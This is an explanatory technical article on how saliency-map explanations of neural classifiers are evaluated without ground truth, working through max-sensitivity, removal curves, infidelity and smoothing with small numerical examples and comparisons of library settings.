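# Max-sensitivity and most-relevant-first perturbation curves: how saliency explanations are scored without ground truth

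## Saliency maps and the missing ground truth

A saliency map explains one output of a machine-learning model by giving each part of the input a number for how much that part mattered to the output. When the input is an image, the parts are usually pixels, and researchers display the numbers as a coloured overlay, so many papers call the result a heatmap. "Sensitivity map" and "attribution map" mean much the same thing.

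People want such maps because an accurate model can be right for bad reasons. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from medical diagnosis. Microscope images of tissue contain artefacts unrelated to the disease, and a model with little training data may rely on them. A map that highlighted the artefact would expose the problem before the model was used in a clinic. But the map itself must be right, and there are usually no known correct values to check it against.

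### The model score and the map

VGG-16, a standard classifier in this research, is a neural network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Each input image is 224 by 224 pixels, or 50,176 pixels in total, and x is the list of its input values. The network computes a score for every class. A saliency map explains one of these scores, normally the highest, which is called the model score, f(x).

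Papers differ on whether f(x) is the raw score (the logit) or the probability that the network derives from it. The probability of "dog" can go up merely because the raw score for "cat" went down. For this reason, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used raw scores to search for images that maximise a class's score.

A saliency map is a list with one number for each input feature. Many methods produce signed numbers, where a positive number marks evidence for the class and a negative number marks evidence against it.

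Even for a very simple model, two reasonable measures of how much each feature matters can give opposite rankings, both of them correct. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, imagine a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years, C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, from two investments, x₁ and x₂. If the person puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the final capital and the second for only $10,000. But an extra dollar in the second adds $10, compared with $1.05 for the first, so by that measure the second matters more. Ancona and colleagues call the rates (1.05 and 10) a local attribution and the contributions ($105,000 and $10,000) a global one.

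### How attribution methods assign importance

Deep networks are far from linear, and researchers have proposed dozens of procedures for producing saliency maps from them. Seven of these procedures appear often in the literature on scoring the maps.

One of the simplest is the gradient. Simonyan and colleagues took the derivative of the model score with respect to each pixel, the rate at which the score changes as that pixel changes, and used its absolute value as the pixel's importance. One backward pass through the network computes the derivatives for all pixels.

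Two popular methods average many gradients rather than using just one. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference input, such as an all-black image, to the real image. It then multiplies each pixel's average by the change in that pixel's value from the reference to the real image. The results add up to the difference in model score between the two images. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method of the same name, which averages the maps computed from many copies of the image, each with random noise added.

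Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the model score backwards through the network, layer by layer. Each neuron receives a share that depends on how much it contributed to the neurons above it, and the rules are designed to keep the total constant, so that the pixel values add up to f(x). Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) stops at the last convolutional layer, after which information about position in the image is lost. It weights that layer's feature maps by their average gradients, adds them and keeps the positive part. The result is a coarse heatmap, 14 by 14 cells for VGG-16.

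The remaining two methods remove parts of the input. Occlusion, which goes back to Zeiler and Fergus's *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), covers one patch of the image at a time and records how far the model's score falls. Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. In a saliency map, a feature's Shapley value is the average effect of adding it to all possible sets of the other features. The number of sets doubles with each additional feature, so researchers have to approximate Shapley values for images.

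### Why there is no answer key

To write down the correct map for an image, an expert would have to know how the network reached its decision. Samek and colleagues point out in their 2020 review that this is what the map is supposed to reveal.

Object locations marked by people are an imperfect substitute for the missing ground truth. Simonyan and colleagues expected salient pixels to coincide with the object's location, and Selvaraju and colleagues tested Grad-CAM partly by drawing a box around the largest bright region of each map and comparing it with a human-drawn box. On VGG-16, the localization error was 56.5% for Grad-CAM and 61.1% for gradient maps. This error is a useful measure of how well a map locates objects, but a much weaker measure of how well it explains a classification, because a classifier may use evidence outside the object or only a small part of the object.

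Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, make the point with a handwritten digit "3". They compare three heatmaps of it:

- A random heatmap carries no information.
- A segmentation heatmap highlights the whole digit and nothing else. As an outline it is perfect, but it gives no hint of why the answer was "3" and not "8" or "9".
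- A relevance heatmap highlights the horizontal bar in the middle and also the blank area on the left, where a stroke is missing.

The blank area is strong evidence for a "3", since a stroke there would turn the digit into something else. A person tracing the digit would leave that area out, so the example shows that an accurate outline can fail as an explanation. It does not prove that the relevance heatmap is right. The heatmap looks convincing because it matches how a human would tell the digits apart, but the network may do it differently.

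The same problem occurs with photographs. Sundararajan and colleagues show an image of a cabbage butterfly in which integrated gradients highlights pixels on both the insect and the leaf. If the classifier uses the leaf as context, a test that rewards only pixels inside the butterfly's bounding box lowers the map's score for correctly highlighting the leaf.

A strange-looking map is therefore hard to interpret. Gradient maps of photographs tend to be speckled with bright pixels in places that look random to a person. Smilkov and colleagues observe that the speckle could accurately reflect how the network works or come from meaningless local fluctuations in the derivative. Having no ground truth, they judged their own method by eye, partly on a random sample of 200 images. The model may also be at fault, since a random classifier will produce random heatmaps, as Samek and colleagues noted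 in 2015. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that every empirical test they could think of failed to separate flaws in the model from flaws in the attribution method, or either from side effects of altering the data. They turned instead to axioms, properties that any reasonable method ought to have.

There is also a deeper difficulty, which would remain even if the network were completely transparent. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁·x₂ at the input (1, 1), where the model score is 1. Nothing about this model is hidden, yet the standard methods disagree about it:

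| Method | Importance of x₁ | Importance of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 1 |
| Occlusion, setting one feature to 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Shapley values, absent features set to 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Integrated gradients from (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |

These rows are all calculated correctly. Setting either feature to zero reduces the score to zero, so occlusion gives each feature full credit. Integrated gradients divides a total of 1 between the features, and the split depends on the starting point. From (1, 0), only x₂ changes, so x₂ gets all the credit. To write an answer key, someone would first have to decide which of these quantities the map is meant to show.

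Researchers can get around part of the problem by training a model to rely on a feature they chose. Sarpong and Commey describe a protocol by Bastings and colleagues for text classifiers, in which researchers plant a shortcut word in the training data, confirm that the trained model relies on it, and check whether a saliency map ranks that word near the top. This provides a correct answer for the planted shortcut, but not for an ordinary model on an ordinary input.

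### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process. An explanation can have either quality without the other, though the two are easy to confuse. They worry about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge will trust a wrong account of how the model made its prediction.

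Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should not be used to test faithfulness. Anyone who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Human-made labels are also flawed because they record what the model ought to use, whereas an explanation should work equally well when the model is wrong.

Measuring whether explanations help people do a task also fails to show whether the explanations are faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg demonstrate this with a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when its model is correct and random punctuation marks when its model is wrong. Users soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and distrust the others, so their decisions improve even though the highlights are completely unfaithful to the model's reasoning.

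They also warn against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation loses information because it simplifies the model, so a determined critic can nearly always find an input where it goes wrong. They ask for graded measures that could show when a method is faithful enough to use. Six years later, the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because the available measures rest on different assumptions and their results can vary across tasks and models.

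### Two indirect questions

Without an answer key, researchers fall back on questions that they can answer by running the model. Two have been especially influential.

Max-sensitivity measures how much a saliency map changes when the input barely changes. It relies on what Jacovi and Goldberg call the prediction assumption, that on similar inputs a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. Two nearly identical images that get nearly identical scores from the model should therefore have nearly identical maps. Gradient maps often don't meet this standard. Smilkov and colleagues tracked one pixel's derivatives while shifting an image by an amount too small for a person to notice. The derivatives changed significantly, even though the network classified the image correctly throughout. Whether this is a fault in the map is debatable, since the network's gradient really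 does fluctuate.

Removal curves test whether the features a saliency map ranks highest affect the output, by tracking the model's score as those features are removed. These curves rely on what Jacovi and Goldberg call the linearity assumption: some parts of the input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent. Jacovi and Goldberg note that parts of the literature use this assumption, but they do not endorse it themselves. One reason for caution is the model x₁·x₂, where removing x₁ eliminates the whole score and removing x₂ afterwards changes nothing, although the two features play identical roles.

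Removing pixels can still correct a hasty visual judgement. Ancona and colleagues compared two maps of a handwritten "0". Integrated gradients highlighted the empty middle of the digit and occlusion did not. A person might prefer the integrated gradients map, since an empty middle is a good reason to call something a zero. They then set pixels to zero one at a time, in the order each map ranked them. At first, removing pixels in the occlusion order had the larger effect on the score. After about 20 pixels, the integrated gradients order had the larger effect. They attribute this to occlusion measuring each pixel on its own, while integrated gradients better captures the combined effect of many pixels.

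### Four meanings of "sensitivity"

The word "sensitivity" has at least four technical meanings in this literature, and some of them pull in opposite directions.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity analysis | Measuring how fast the model score changes when a feature changes, usually with the gradient |
| Sensitivity axiom | If the input and the reference differ in one feature and have different model scores, that feature must get a non-zero number |
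| Sensitivity-n | For every set of n features, the map's numbers for the set add up to the fall in model score when the set is removed |
| Max-sensitivity | The largest change in the map when the input moves by at most a chosen small radius |

Sensitivity analysis describes the model and produces rates, such as the 1.05 and 10 in the investment example. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a study of neural networks in geoscience, suggests using units to tell sensitivities from contributions. A sensitivity is measured in units of output per unit of input, and a contribution in units of output. Researchers use the term "sensitivity" loosely, though. Zeiler and Fergus called their occlusion experiments a sensitivity analysis, and Smilkov and colleagues use "sensitivity map" for maps of every kind.

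Gradient-based sensitivity analysis fails the sensitivity axiom, a requirement on attribution methods. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-feature example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat. At x = 2, with 0 as the reference, the feature is responsible for the entire rise from 0 to 1, but the gradient is zero. Integrated gradients assigns the feature 1. A companion axiom requires methods to assign zero to any feature the function does not depend on.

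Sensitivity-n, which Ancona and colleagues introduced, tests whether a map's values for any n features sum to the change in output when those features are removed. In the x₁·x₂ example, occlusion passes for n = 1, because removing either feature lowers the output by 1. It fails for n = 2, because its values sum to 2 but removing both features lowers the output by only 1. Integrated gradients from (0, 0) passes for n = 2 and fails for n = 1. Ancona and colleagues proved that the methods they studied pass for every n only when the model behaves linearly. They therefore measure how closely the sums correlate with the actual changes over 100 random sets of features for each n, and a higher correlation is better.

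Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) defined max-sensitivity in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*. It measures how much the saliency map changes when the input changes, not how much the model's score changes, and a high value is usually a bad sign. For example, the score of the linear model f(x) = 10x changes ten times as much as its input, but its gradient is 10 everywhere, so its gradient map never changes and its max-sensitivity is zero.

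## How max-sensitivity is defined and computed

Write Φ(f, x) for the saliency map that an attribution method produces for model f at input x, and y for any input within a small radius r of x. In this notation, Yeh and colleagues define max-sensitivity as:

SENS_MAX(Φ, f, x, r) = max ‖Φ(f, y) − Φ(f, x)‖, over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of a list of numbers, and the definition works with any norm. In their experiments, Yeh and colleagues measured the difference between two maps with the L2 norm (square the entries, add them up and take the square root) and the distance between two inputs with the L∞ norm (the largest change in any single feature). Under the L∞ norm, y can be any image in which no pixel value has changed by more than r, even if all of them have changed.

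For images, the choice of norm matters greatly. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, three per pixel. If each value changes by 0.1, the L∞ distance is 0.1 but the L2 distance is about 39. The scale of the inputs matters too. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.1 is about 25 of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image. Many classifiers first divide pixel values by their standard deviation, typically around 0.225 for photographs, and on that scale a radius of 0.1 is only about 6 steps.

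### An example with two features

The model f(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂) returns the larger of its two features. ReLU networks compute many such maxima, since ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). In this example, the input is (1, 0.98) and the L∞ radius is 0.02.

At this input x₁ is larger, so the score depends only on x₁ and the gradient map is (1, 0). Within the radius, x₁ can fall to 0.98 while x₂ rises to 1. The gradient map then becomes (0, 1), although the model score is still exactly 1. The two maps differ by (−1, 1), which has length √2, or about 1.414. The gradient takes only these two values, so its max-sensitivity is about 1.414.

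Shapley values change much less. Suppose absent features are set to zero, which Sarpong and Commey call a single-reference value function. If x₁ is added first, it contributes 1 and x₂ then contributes nothing. If x₂ is added first, it contributes 0.98 and x₁ contributes the remaining 0.02. Averaging the two orders gives a map of (0.51, 0.49). When the features swap values, the map becomes (0.49, 0.51), a change of 0.028. The largest change in the neighbourhood is 0.032, at (1.02, 0.96), where the gap between the features is wider. If the features were pixel values capped at 1, that neighbour would not exist and the maximum would be 0.028.

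The gradient's score also changes abruptly with the radius, so comparing methods at a single radius can be misleading. Below a radius of 0.01, x₂ cannot overtake x₁, so the gradient's max-sensitivity is zero. Just above 0.01, it jumps to 1.414 and stays there. For Shapley values, max-sensitivity grows steadily, at about 1.58 times the radius. The gradient therefore looks more stable than Shapley values at a radius of 0.009 (0 against 0.014) but far less stable at 0.02 (1.414 against 0.032).

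### Rates and averages

Differentiating the gradient map, another possible way to measure stability, would not detect the problem in this model. The map is constant on each side of the line x₁ = x₂, so its derivative is zero everywhere except on the line, where it does not exist. At (1, 0.98), the derivative is zero, which would wrongly suggest perfect stability.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed a measure that does compare maps at separate points. Their local Lipschitz estimate divides the change in the map by the distance between the inputs:

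L = max ‖Φ(f, x + δ) − Φ(f, x)‖ / ‖δ‖, over all non-zero δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ r

This is a rate of change, whereas max-sensitivity is an amount. A simple inequality connects the two. For any allowed δ, the change in the map equals the ratio times ‖δ‖. The ratio is at most L and ‖δ‖ is at most r, so the change is at most r × L. This holds for every neighbour, including the one where the map changes most, and therefore

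SENS_MAX ≤ r × L

In the example, L is 1.58 for Shapley values. Multiplying it by 0.02 gives a bound of 0.032, which equals the true max-sensitivity. For the gradient, each feature has to move by just over 0.01 to reverse the map, which makes L about 141. The bound is then 2.83, twice the true value.

The inequality gives no upper limit on L, even when max-sensitivity is modest. If the input is (1, 0.9998), each feature needs to move by only about 0.0001 before the gradient map flips, and L rises to about 14,100. As the input approaches the line, the distance to the flip shrinks towards zero but the jump in the map stays at 1.414, so L grows without limit while max-sensitivity remains 1.414. By the triangle inequality, max-sensitivity cannot exceed twice the length of the longest map in the neighbourhood, so it is finite whenever the maps are.

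This is one reason Yeh and colleagues prefer max-sensitivity for deep networks. The gradient of a ReLU network can jump wherever a neuron switches on or off, and there are many such places. However, the ratio distinguishes an input close to a jump from one further away, while max-sensitivity gives both 1.414.

Average sensitivity takes the mean change over the neighbourhood instead of the maximum. In the example, one eighth of the neighbourhood lies across the line, so the gradient's average sensitivity is 1.414 / 8, or 0.177. Rare reversals have little effect on the average. If x₂ were 0.964, only 0.5% of the neighbourhood would lie across the line, and the average would fall to 0.007 while max-sensitivity stayed at 1.414.

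Two benchmarks from 2026 computed both max-sensitivity and average sensitivity. In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) tested 13 attribution methods on models that read documents and found that the two measures ranked the methods in a similar order. In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) found large gaps between the two measures. In one group of misclassified samples, the average sensitivity of feature ablation, a form of occlusion, was at most 0.862, while its max-sensitivity reached 72.6. They conclude that explanations can look stable on average and still be highly sensitive to particular perturbations.

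That may be true, but these figures are weak evidence for it. Pereira and colleagues used 20 perturbations per sample, and the largest of 20 non-negative numbers cannot be more than 20 times their mean, yet the max-sensitivity reported here is 84 times the average sensitivity. Their mean scores for LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model around the input, are 0.134 for average sensitivity and 0.132 for max-sensitivity, but a maximum cannot be smaller than the average of the same numbers. The two measures must have used different random draws or settings, so some of the gap does not come from rare instabilities.

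### Estimating the maximum by sampling

For a real network, nobody can check every neighbour of an image. Researchers try a few at random:

1. Compute the map for the original input.
2. Add a random number between −r and r to each feature.
3. Compute the map for the perturbed input, explaining the same class as before.
4. Measure the difference between the two maps.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times and keep the largest difference.

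Yeh and colleagues used a radius of 0.1 and 50 perturbations, and averaged the results over 50 images.

The right answer is known in the two-feature example, so the example can be used to test this procedure. The gradient map flips if the noise added to x₂ exceeds the noise added to x₁ by more than 0.02. The possible pairs of noise values form a square, and the pairs that cause a flip form a triangle covering one eighth of it, so a single perturbation has a 12.5% chance of causing a flip. The chance that none causes a flip is 0.875¹⁰, or 26%, with ten perturbations and 0.1% with 50. In that case, the procedure reports a perfect score of zero.

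The number of samples therefore affects the score. Over many runs, the same gradient map would average 1.04 with 10 perturbations and 1.41 with 50. Sampling misses the flip more often when it is in a far corner of the neighbourhood. If x₂ is 0.964, 10 perturbations miss it 95% of the time, 50 miss it 78%, and 200 miss it 37%.

These errors are all underestimates, because every sampled point is a neighbour of x and the true maximum is therefore at least as large as the largest difference found. More samples can raise this lower bound but never reduce it. Average sensitivity does not have this bias, because the expected value of a sample mean is the true mean. Yeh and colleagues say that sampling can estimate max-sensitivity robustly. This is true in the sense that the estimate is always finite, but it may still be far from the maximum.

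Using more samples takes longer, because each one requires a whole new map. *FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) introduced a variant of integrated gradients whose path depends on the model's predictions. On ResNet-152, a large image classifier, this method took about 319 seconds per image. At that speed, 10 perturbations, which require 11 maps, would take almost an hour for one image, and 200 perturbations would take about 18 hours.

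### Scaling the maps

The definition does not rescale maps before comparing them, so multiplying all of a method's values by 10 multiplies its max-sensitivity by 10. This makes it hard to compare methods whose maps have different units. Yeh and colleagues therefore scaled every map to length 1 before comparing it with another. Captum, a library of explanation methods for the PyTorch framework, instead divides the difference between the maps by the length of the original map, or by 1 if the original map is all zeros.

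The two approaches can give quite different results. The table shows the true max-sensitivity of four methods for max(x₁, x₂) at (1, 0.98), again with a radius of 0.02.

| Method | Original map | No scaling | Both maps scaled to length 1 | Difference divided by length of original map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 0) | 1.414 | 1.414 | 1.414 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 1.414 | 1.414 | 1.414 |
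| Occlusion, setting one feature to 0 | (0.02, 0) | 0.040 | 1.414 | 2.000 |
| Shapley values, absent features set to 0 | (0.51, 0.49) | 0.032 | 0.040 | 0.045 |

Integrated gradients does no better than the plain gradient. It averages the gradients along the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 0.98), but these are all the same because the line stays on one side of x₁ = x₂.

With occlusion, removing x₁ lowers the model's score by only 0.02, because x₂ takes over, and removing x₂ has no effect. The map's values and the changes in them are tiny, so without scaling, occlusion looks almost as stable as Shapley values. With both maps scaled to length 1, it looks exactly as unstable as the gradient, since all the credit can pass from one feature to the other. Captum's approach, which divides by the original map's length, gives a still higher max-sensitivity because of the neighbour (1.02, 0.96). The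 map there is (0.06, 0), which has the same direction as the original but is three times as long. Scaling both maps to length 1 removes this difference.

The right scaling depends on how people will use the map. Software usually rescales a heatmap's colours, so only the relative pattern matters to someone looking at it. Someone who reads the numbers as contributions to the score also cares about their size.

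### One name, several calculations

Software and papers differ in their radius, number of samples and scaling. Quantus, a library for evaluating explanations, uses 200 perturbations and a noise bound of 0.2 by default. Its score is a ratio of two norms that the user can choose separately. Its documentation is inconsistent about whether it also normalises the maps by default, since the option is off in the function's signature but on in the description. The description also lists Gaussian noise as the default, which has no fixed maximum size and so does not match the neighbourhood in the definition. Quantus' *Tutorial Getting Started* instead uses uniform noise, a bound of 0.1 and 10 perturbations.

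| Source | Radius or noise bound | Perturbations per input | Scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeh and colleagues | 0.1 | 50 | Both maps scaled to length 1 |
| Captum defaults | 0.02 | 10 | Difference divided by length of original map |
| Quantus defaults | 0.2 | 200 | Ratio of two norms chosen by the user |
| Pereira and colleagues | 0.01 to 0.05 | 20 | Computed with Quantus |
| Martino and Tschiatschek | 0.02 | 10 | Both maps scaled to length 1, then difference divided by length of the noise |

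The last row is a Lipschitz estimate. Martino and Tschiatschek call their measure max-sensitivity, but unlike the original definition, it divides by the size of the perturbation. The tint library offers the Lipschitz version as a separate metric under its own name, with the same radius and number of samples as Captum.

In the two-feature example, this division would turn the gradient's 1.414 into a score between 50 and 100, depending on which flip the sampling found. For images, the division makes scores much smaller, because random noise of up to 0.02 on each of 150,528 input values has an L2 length of about 4.5. Martino and Tschiatschek report a median of 0.083 for standard integrated gradients on ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-152. Multiplying by 4.5 to undo the division gives a change of about 0.37 between maps of length 1. Yeh and colleagues reported 0.93 for integrated gradients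 on photographs from the same collection. The elevenfold difference between 0.083 and 0.93 comes mostly from the division, though Yeh and colleagues also used a radius five times as large.

Dividing by the length of the noise also favours models with larger inputs. Inception-v3, another classifier in the *FRInGe* experiments, normally takes 299 by 299 pixel images, for which the noise is about a third longer. The same change in the map then scores about 25% lower.

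Even a single paper may mix scales. Two maps of length 1 can differ by at most 2, when they point in opposite directions. An appendix table by Yeh and colleagues contains scores of up to 2.36, which maps of length 1 cannot produce. A max-sensitivity score is hard to interpret without the radius, both norms, the number of samples and the scaling.

### What sampling misses in images

With two features, 50 random samples were enough to find the flip almost every time, but with thousands of features, 50 samples may have no realistic chance of finding it.

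Suppose a model takes a grey image of 224 by 224 pixels and returns the average brightness of its left or right half, whichever is larger. The left half averages 0.50, the right half averages 0.48, and the radius is again 0.02. Darkening every pixel on the left by slightly more than 0.01 and brightening every pixel on the right by the same amount makes the right half brighter. The gradient map then moves entirely from the left half to the right. With the original and new maps each scaled to length 1, the max-sensitivity is 1.414, as before.

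Random noise will not find this neighbour, because each half has 25,088 pixels and independent changes to that many pixels almost cancel out when averaged. The noise changes the difference between the two averages by about 0.0001 (one standard deviation), but a flip requires a change of 0.02, 194 times as large. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the probability that such averages land far from their expected values, puts the probability of a flip below 1 in 10²⁷⁰⁰ for each sample, so the procedure would report zero however long it ran.

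Real networks are less extreme because they have many neurons close to the point of switching on or off. Random noise flips some of them, so sampled scores for gradient-based maps are usually well above zero. But those scores mostly reflect how a map responds to typical noise, which may also be why Saifullah and colleagues found such similar rankings for maximum and average sensitivity. When noise affects thousands of input values independently, random draws tend to have similar effects, so the largest score from a few draws is close to their average.

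Typical behaviour may be the right thing to measure if the concern is camera sensor noise, but it offers much less reassurance against deliberate manipulation. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou searched directly for harmful perturbations and produced images that looked unchanged to a person but had very different saliency maps. Such a search also gives only a lower bound on max-sensitivity, though often a much higher one than random sampling does.

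Finding an upper bound on max-sensitivity requires knowledge of the model. Yeh and colleagues show that if the norm of the model's matrix of second derivatives is at most H throughout the neighbourhood, the max-sensitivity of its gradient map is at most H × r. No such H exists for a ReLU network in a neighbourhood where its gradient jumps.

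## Infidelity, and how smoothing changes both scores

A method that returns the same map for every input has a max-sensitivity of zero, the best possible score. The map could be all zeros, or a bright spot in the middle of every image, produced without ever running the model. Yeh and colleagues raise this objection to their own metric. Scaling the maps to length 1 doesn't help, since a constant bright spot stays constant. Yeh and colleagues also object that if the model's behaviour changes near an input, an accurate map has to change with it, so lowering max-sensitivity could make the map less accurate.

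Max-sensitivity therefore has to be paired with a measure that checks the map against the model. Yeh and colleagues proposed one such measure, infidelity. The evaluator perturbs the input, uses the map to predict how far the model's score will fall, and compares the prediction with the actual fall.

### Scoring a map by its predictions

Let I be a list of the amounts subtracted from each feature, drawn at random from a distribution that the evaluator chooses. Infidelity is the mean squared error of the predictions:

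INFD(Φ, f, x) = E[(I·Φ(f, x) − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

The product I·Φ is the sum, over all features, of the change in each feature times its number in the map. E is the average over draws of I. A perfect score is zero. The formula is meant for a map of rates, like the gradient. For a map of contributions, such as occlusion or Shapley values with absent features set to zero, the evaluator first divides each number by the feature's value.

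For the model max(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 0.98), suppose that I sets x₁, x₂ or both to zero, with equal probability. Removing x₁ lowers the score by 0.02, removing x₂ has no effect, and removing both lowers it by 1. The gradient map (1, 0) predicts falls of 1, 0 and 1. Its only error is 0.98, for x₁, so its infidelity is 0.98² / 3, or 0.320. The zero map predicts no fall in any case. Its errors are 0.02, 0 and 1, so its infidelity is 0.333, only slightly worse than the gradient's.

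### Squared errors and correlations

Infidelity generalises sensitivity-n, a test that removes sets of n features and correlates the sum of their attributions with the fall in score. Ancona and colleagues ran that test on about a thousand inputs per dataset, with n from one to about 80% of the features. For occlusion, the correlation was highest for single features and fell steadily as n grew. On a shallow text classifier, all the methods had almost perfect correlations for nearly every n, which suggests that the classifier was close to linear.

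Two other metrics are closely related to infidelity. *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) removes features one at a time and correlates the drops in the predicted class's probability with the features' relevance scores. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (Bhatt, Weller and Moura, 2020) defines what others now call faithfulness correlation. This metric removes random sets of a fixed number of features and correlates the sum of the map's values over each set with the resulting fall in score. The German research centre DFKI groups these metrics together in its catalogue of explanation metrics. They differ mainly in which features the evaluator perturbs and in whether the comparison uses a correlation or a squared error.

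Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so multiplying a map by ten doesn't change the result. If all the sets have the same size, adding a constant to every feature's number doesn't change it either. In the two-feature example, the single-feature correlation is 1 for the gradient, occlusion and Shapley values, because all three rank x₁ above x₂ and two points always lie on a straight line. For the zero map, the correlation is undefined. Infidelity is defined for all four maps, but it depends on their scale.

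### The perturbation decides which map is best

For a given distribution of I, finding the map with the lowest infidelity is an ordinary least-squares regression of the falls in score on the perturbations, without an intercept. The solution is

Φ* = (E[I Iᵀ])⁻¹ E[I (f(x) − f(x − I))]

as long as the matrix E[I Iᵀ] has an inverse. Yeh and colleagues show that several familiar methods are solutions for particular choices of I. The table gives the best map for the two-feature example, written as contributions to the score.

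| What I does | Best map | Values in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers one feature by a tiny amount | Gradient times input | (1, 0) |
| Sets one feature to zero | Occlusion | (0.02, 0) |
| Removes random sets of features, with Shapley weights | Shapley values | (0.51, 0.49) |
| Removes x₁, x₂ or both, equally often | No standard method | (0.35, 0.33) |

The gradient and occlusion rows follow from the definition. If the perturbation I changes only one feature at a time, a map that records each resulting change in score matches it exactly, so its infidelity is zero.

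For Shapley values, the evaluator removes a set of k of the d features with a weight proportional to (d − 1) / (C(d, k) · k · (d − k)), where C(d, k) is the number of sets of that size. When k equals d, the denominator is zero and the weight is infinite. In practice, this means the map's contributions must add up exactly to the fall in score when all features are removed. In the example, they must add up to 1, although the two single removals lower the score by only 0.02 and 0. The contributions therefore overstate the single effects by 0.98 in total, and the squared error is smallest when each feature takes half of that excess, which gives 0.51 and 0.49.

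If the perturbation I always removes the whole input at once, any map whose contributions add up to the resulting change in the model's output has an infidelity of zero. Integrated gradients meets this condition, but so do infinitely many maps that divide the total arbitrarily.

A low infidelity may therefore only show that the evaluator and the attribution method use the same perturbation. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) constructs a model with four features and a score of 20. Removing the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1, so a map with these values has zero infidelity for single removals. But single removals don't show how features combine. Removing the map's top two features together lowers the score by 14, while removing its bottom two together lowers it by 19.

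Shanklin and colleagues argue that such disagreements arise because it is unsettled what the map is meant to show, and that its intended use should decide that. Intended use is also a reasonable basis for choosing I. For example, someone who wants to know what would happen if a sensor failed should remove that sensor's readings, and someone interested in slight measurement errors should use slight perturbations.

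### Two theorems about smoothing

Smoothing, as in SmoothGrad, replaces the map at x with a weighted average of the maps at nearby points. Yeh and colleagues generalize this to any choice of weights, called a kernel, and any attribution method.

In the two-feature example, if smoothing adds uniform noise of up to 0.2 to each feature, x₂ exceeds x₁ in 45.1% of draws. The gradient is (0, 1) in those draws and (1, 0) in the rest. Averaging these gives a smoothed map of about (0.549, 0.451). If x₁ and x₂ swap values, the map becomes (0.451, 0.549), a change of 0.138. This is the largest change within a radius of 0.02, so smoothing lowers max-sensitivity from 1.414 to 0.138.

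By the first theorem, the smoothed map's max-sensitivity at x is at most the average of the original method's max-sensitivity over the smoothing region. When the input moves, every point in the average moves by the same amount. The change in the smoothed map is the average of the changes at those points, and no change can exceed the max-sensitivity at its own point. In the example, the gradient can flip only at points where x₁ and x₂ are within 0.04 of each other, which make up 18.75% of the smoothing region. The theorem's upper bound is therefore 0.1875 × 1.414, or 0.265, about twice the true value.

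Infidelity also improves in the example, from 0.320 to 0.158. The smoothed gradient predicts falls of 0.549 for removing x₁, 0.442 for removing x₂ and 0.991 for removing both, against actual falls of 0.02, 0 and 1. It has a sizeable error on each single removal, where the gradient had one on only one of them, but each error is about half as large. Because infidelity squares the errors, the two medium errors add less to the score than the one large error did.

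The second theorem gives conditions for this to happen:

INFD(smoothed map at x) ≤ C₂ / (1 − 2√C₁) × average INFD of the original maps over the smoothing region

C₁ measures how much the model's response to I varies across the smoothing region, relative to the nearby maps' errors in predicting the response at x. It is small when the maps vary a lot across the region while the model's response varies little. C₂ measures how much of the nearby maps' error remains after averaging. It is never more than 1, and it is small when some maps overestimate the response and others underestimate it.

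Yeh and colleagues state the theorem for C₁ up to 1/√2 (about 0.71), but this condition is too loose. Their proof ends by dividing by 1 − 2√C₁, which is valid only if C₁ is below 1/4. At C₁ = 0.71 the denominator is about −0.68, so the theorem would require infidelity to be negative, which is impossible for an average of squares.

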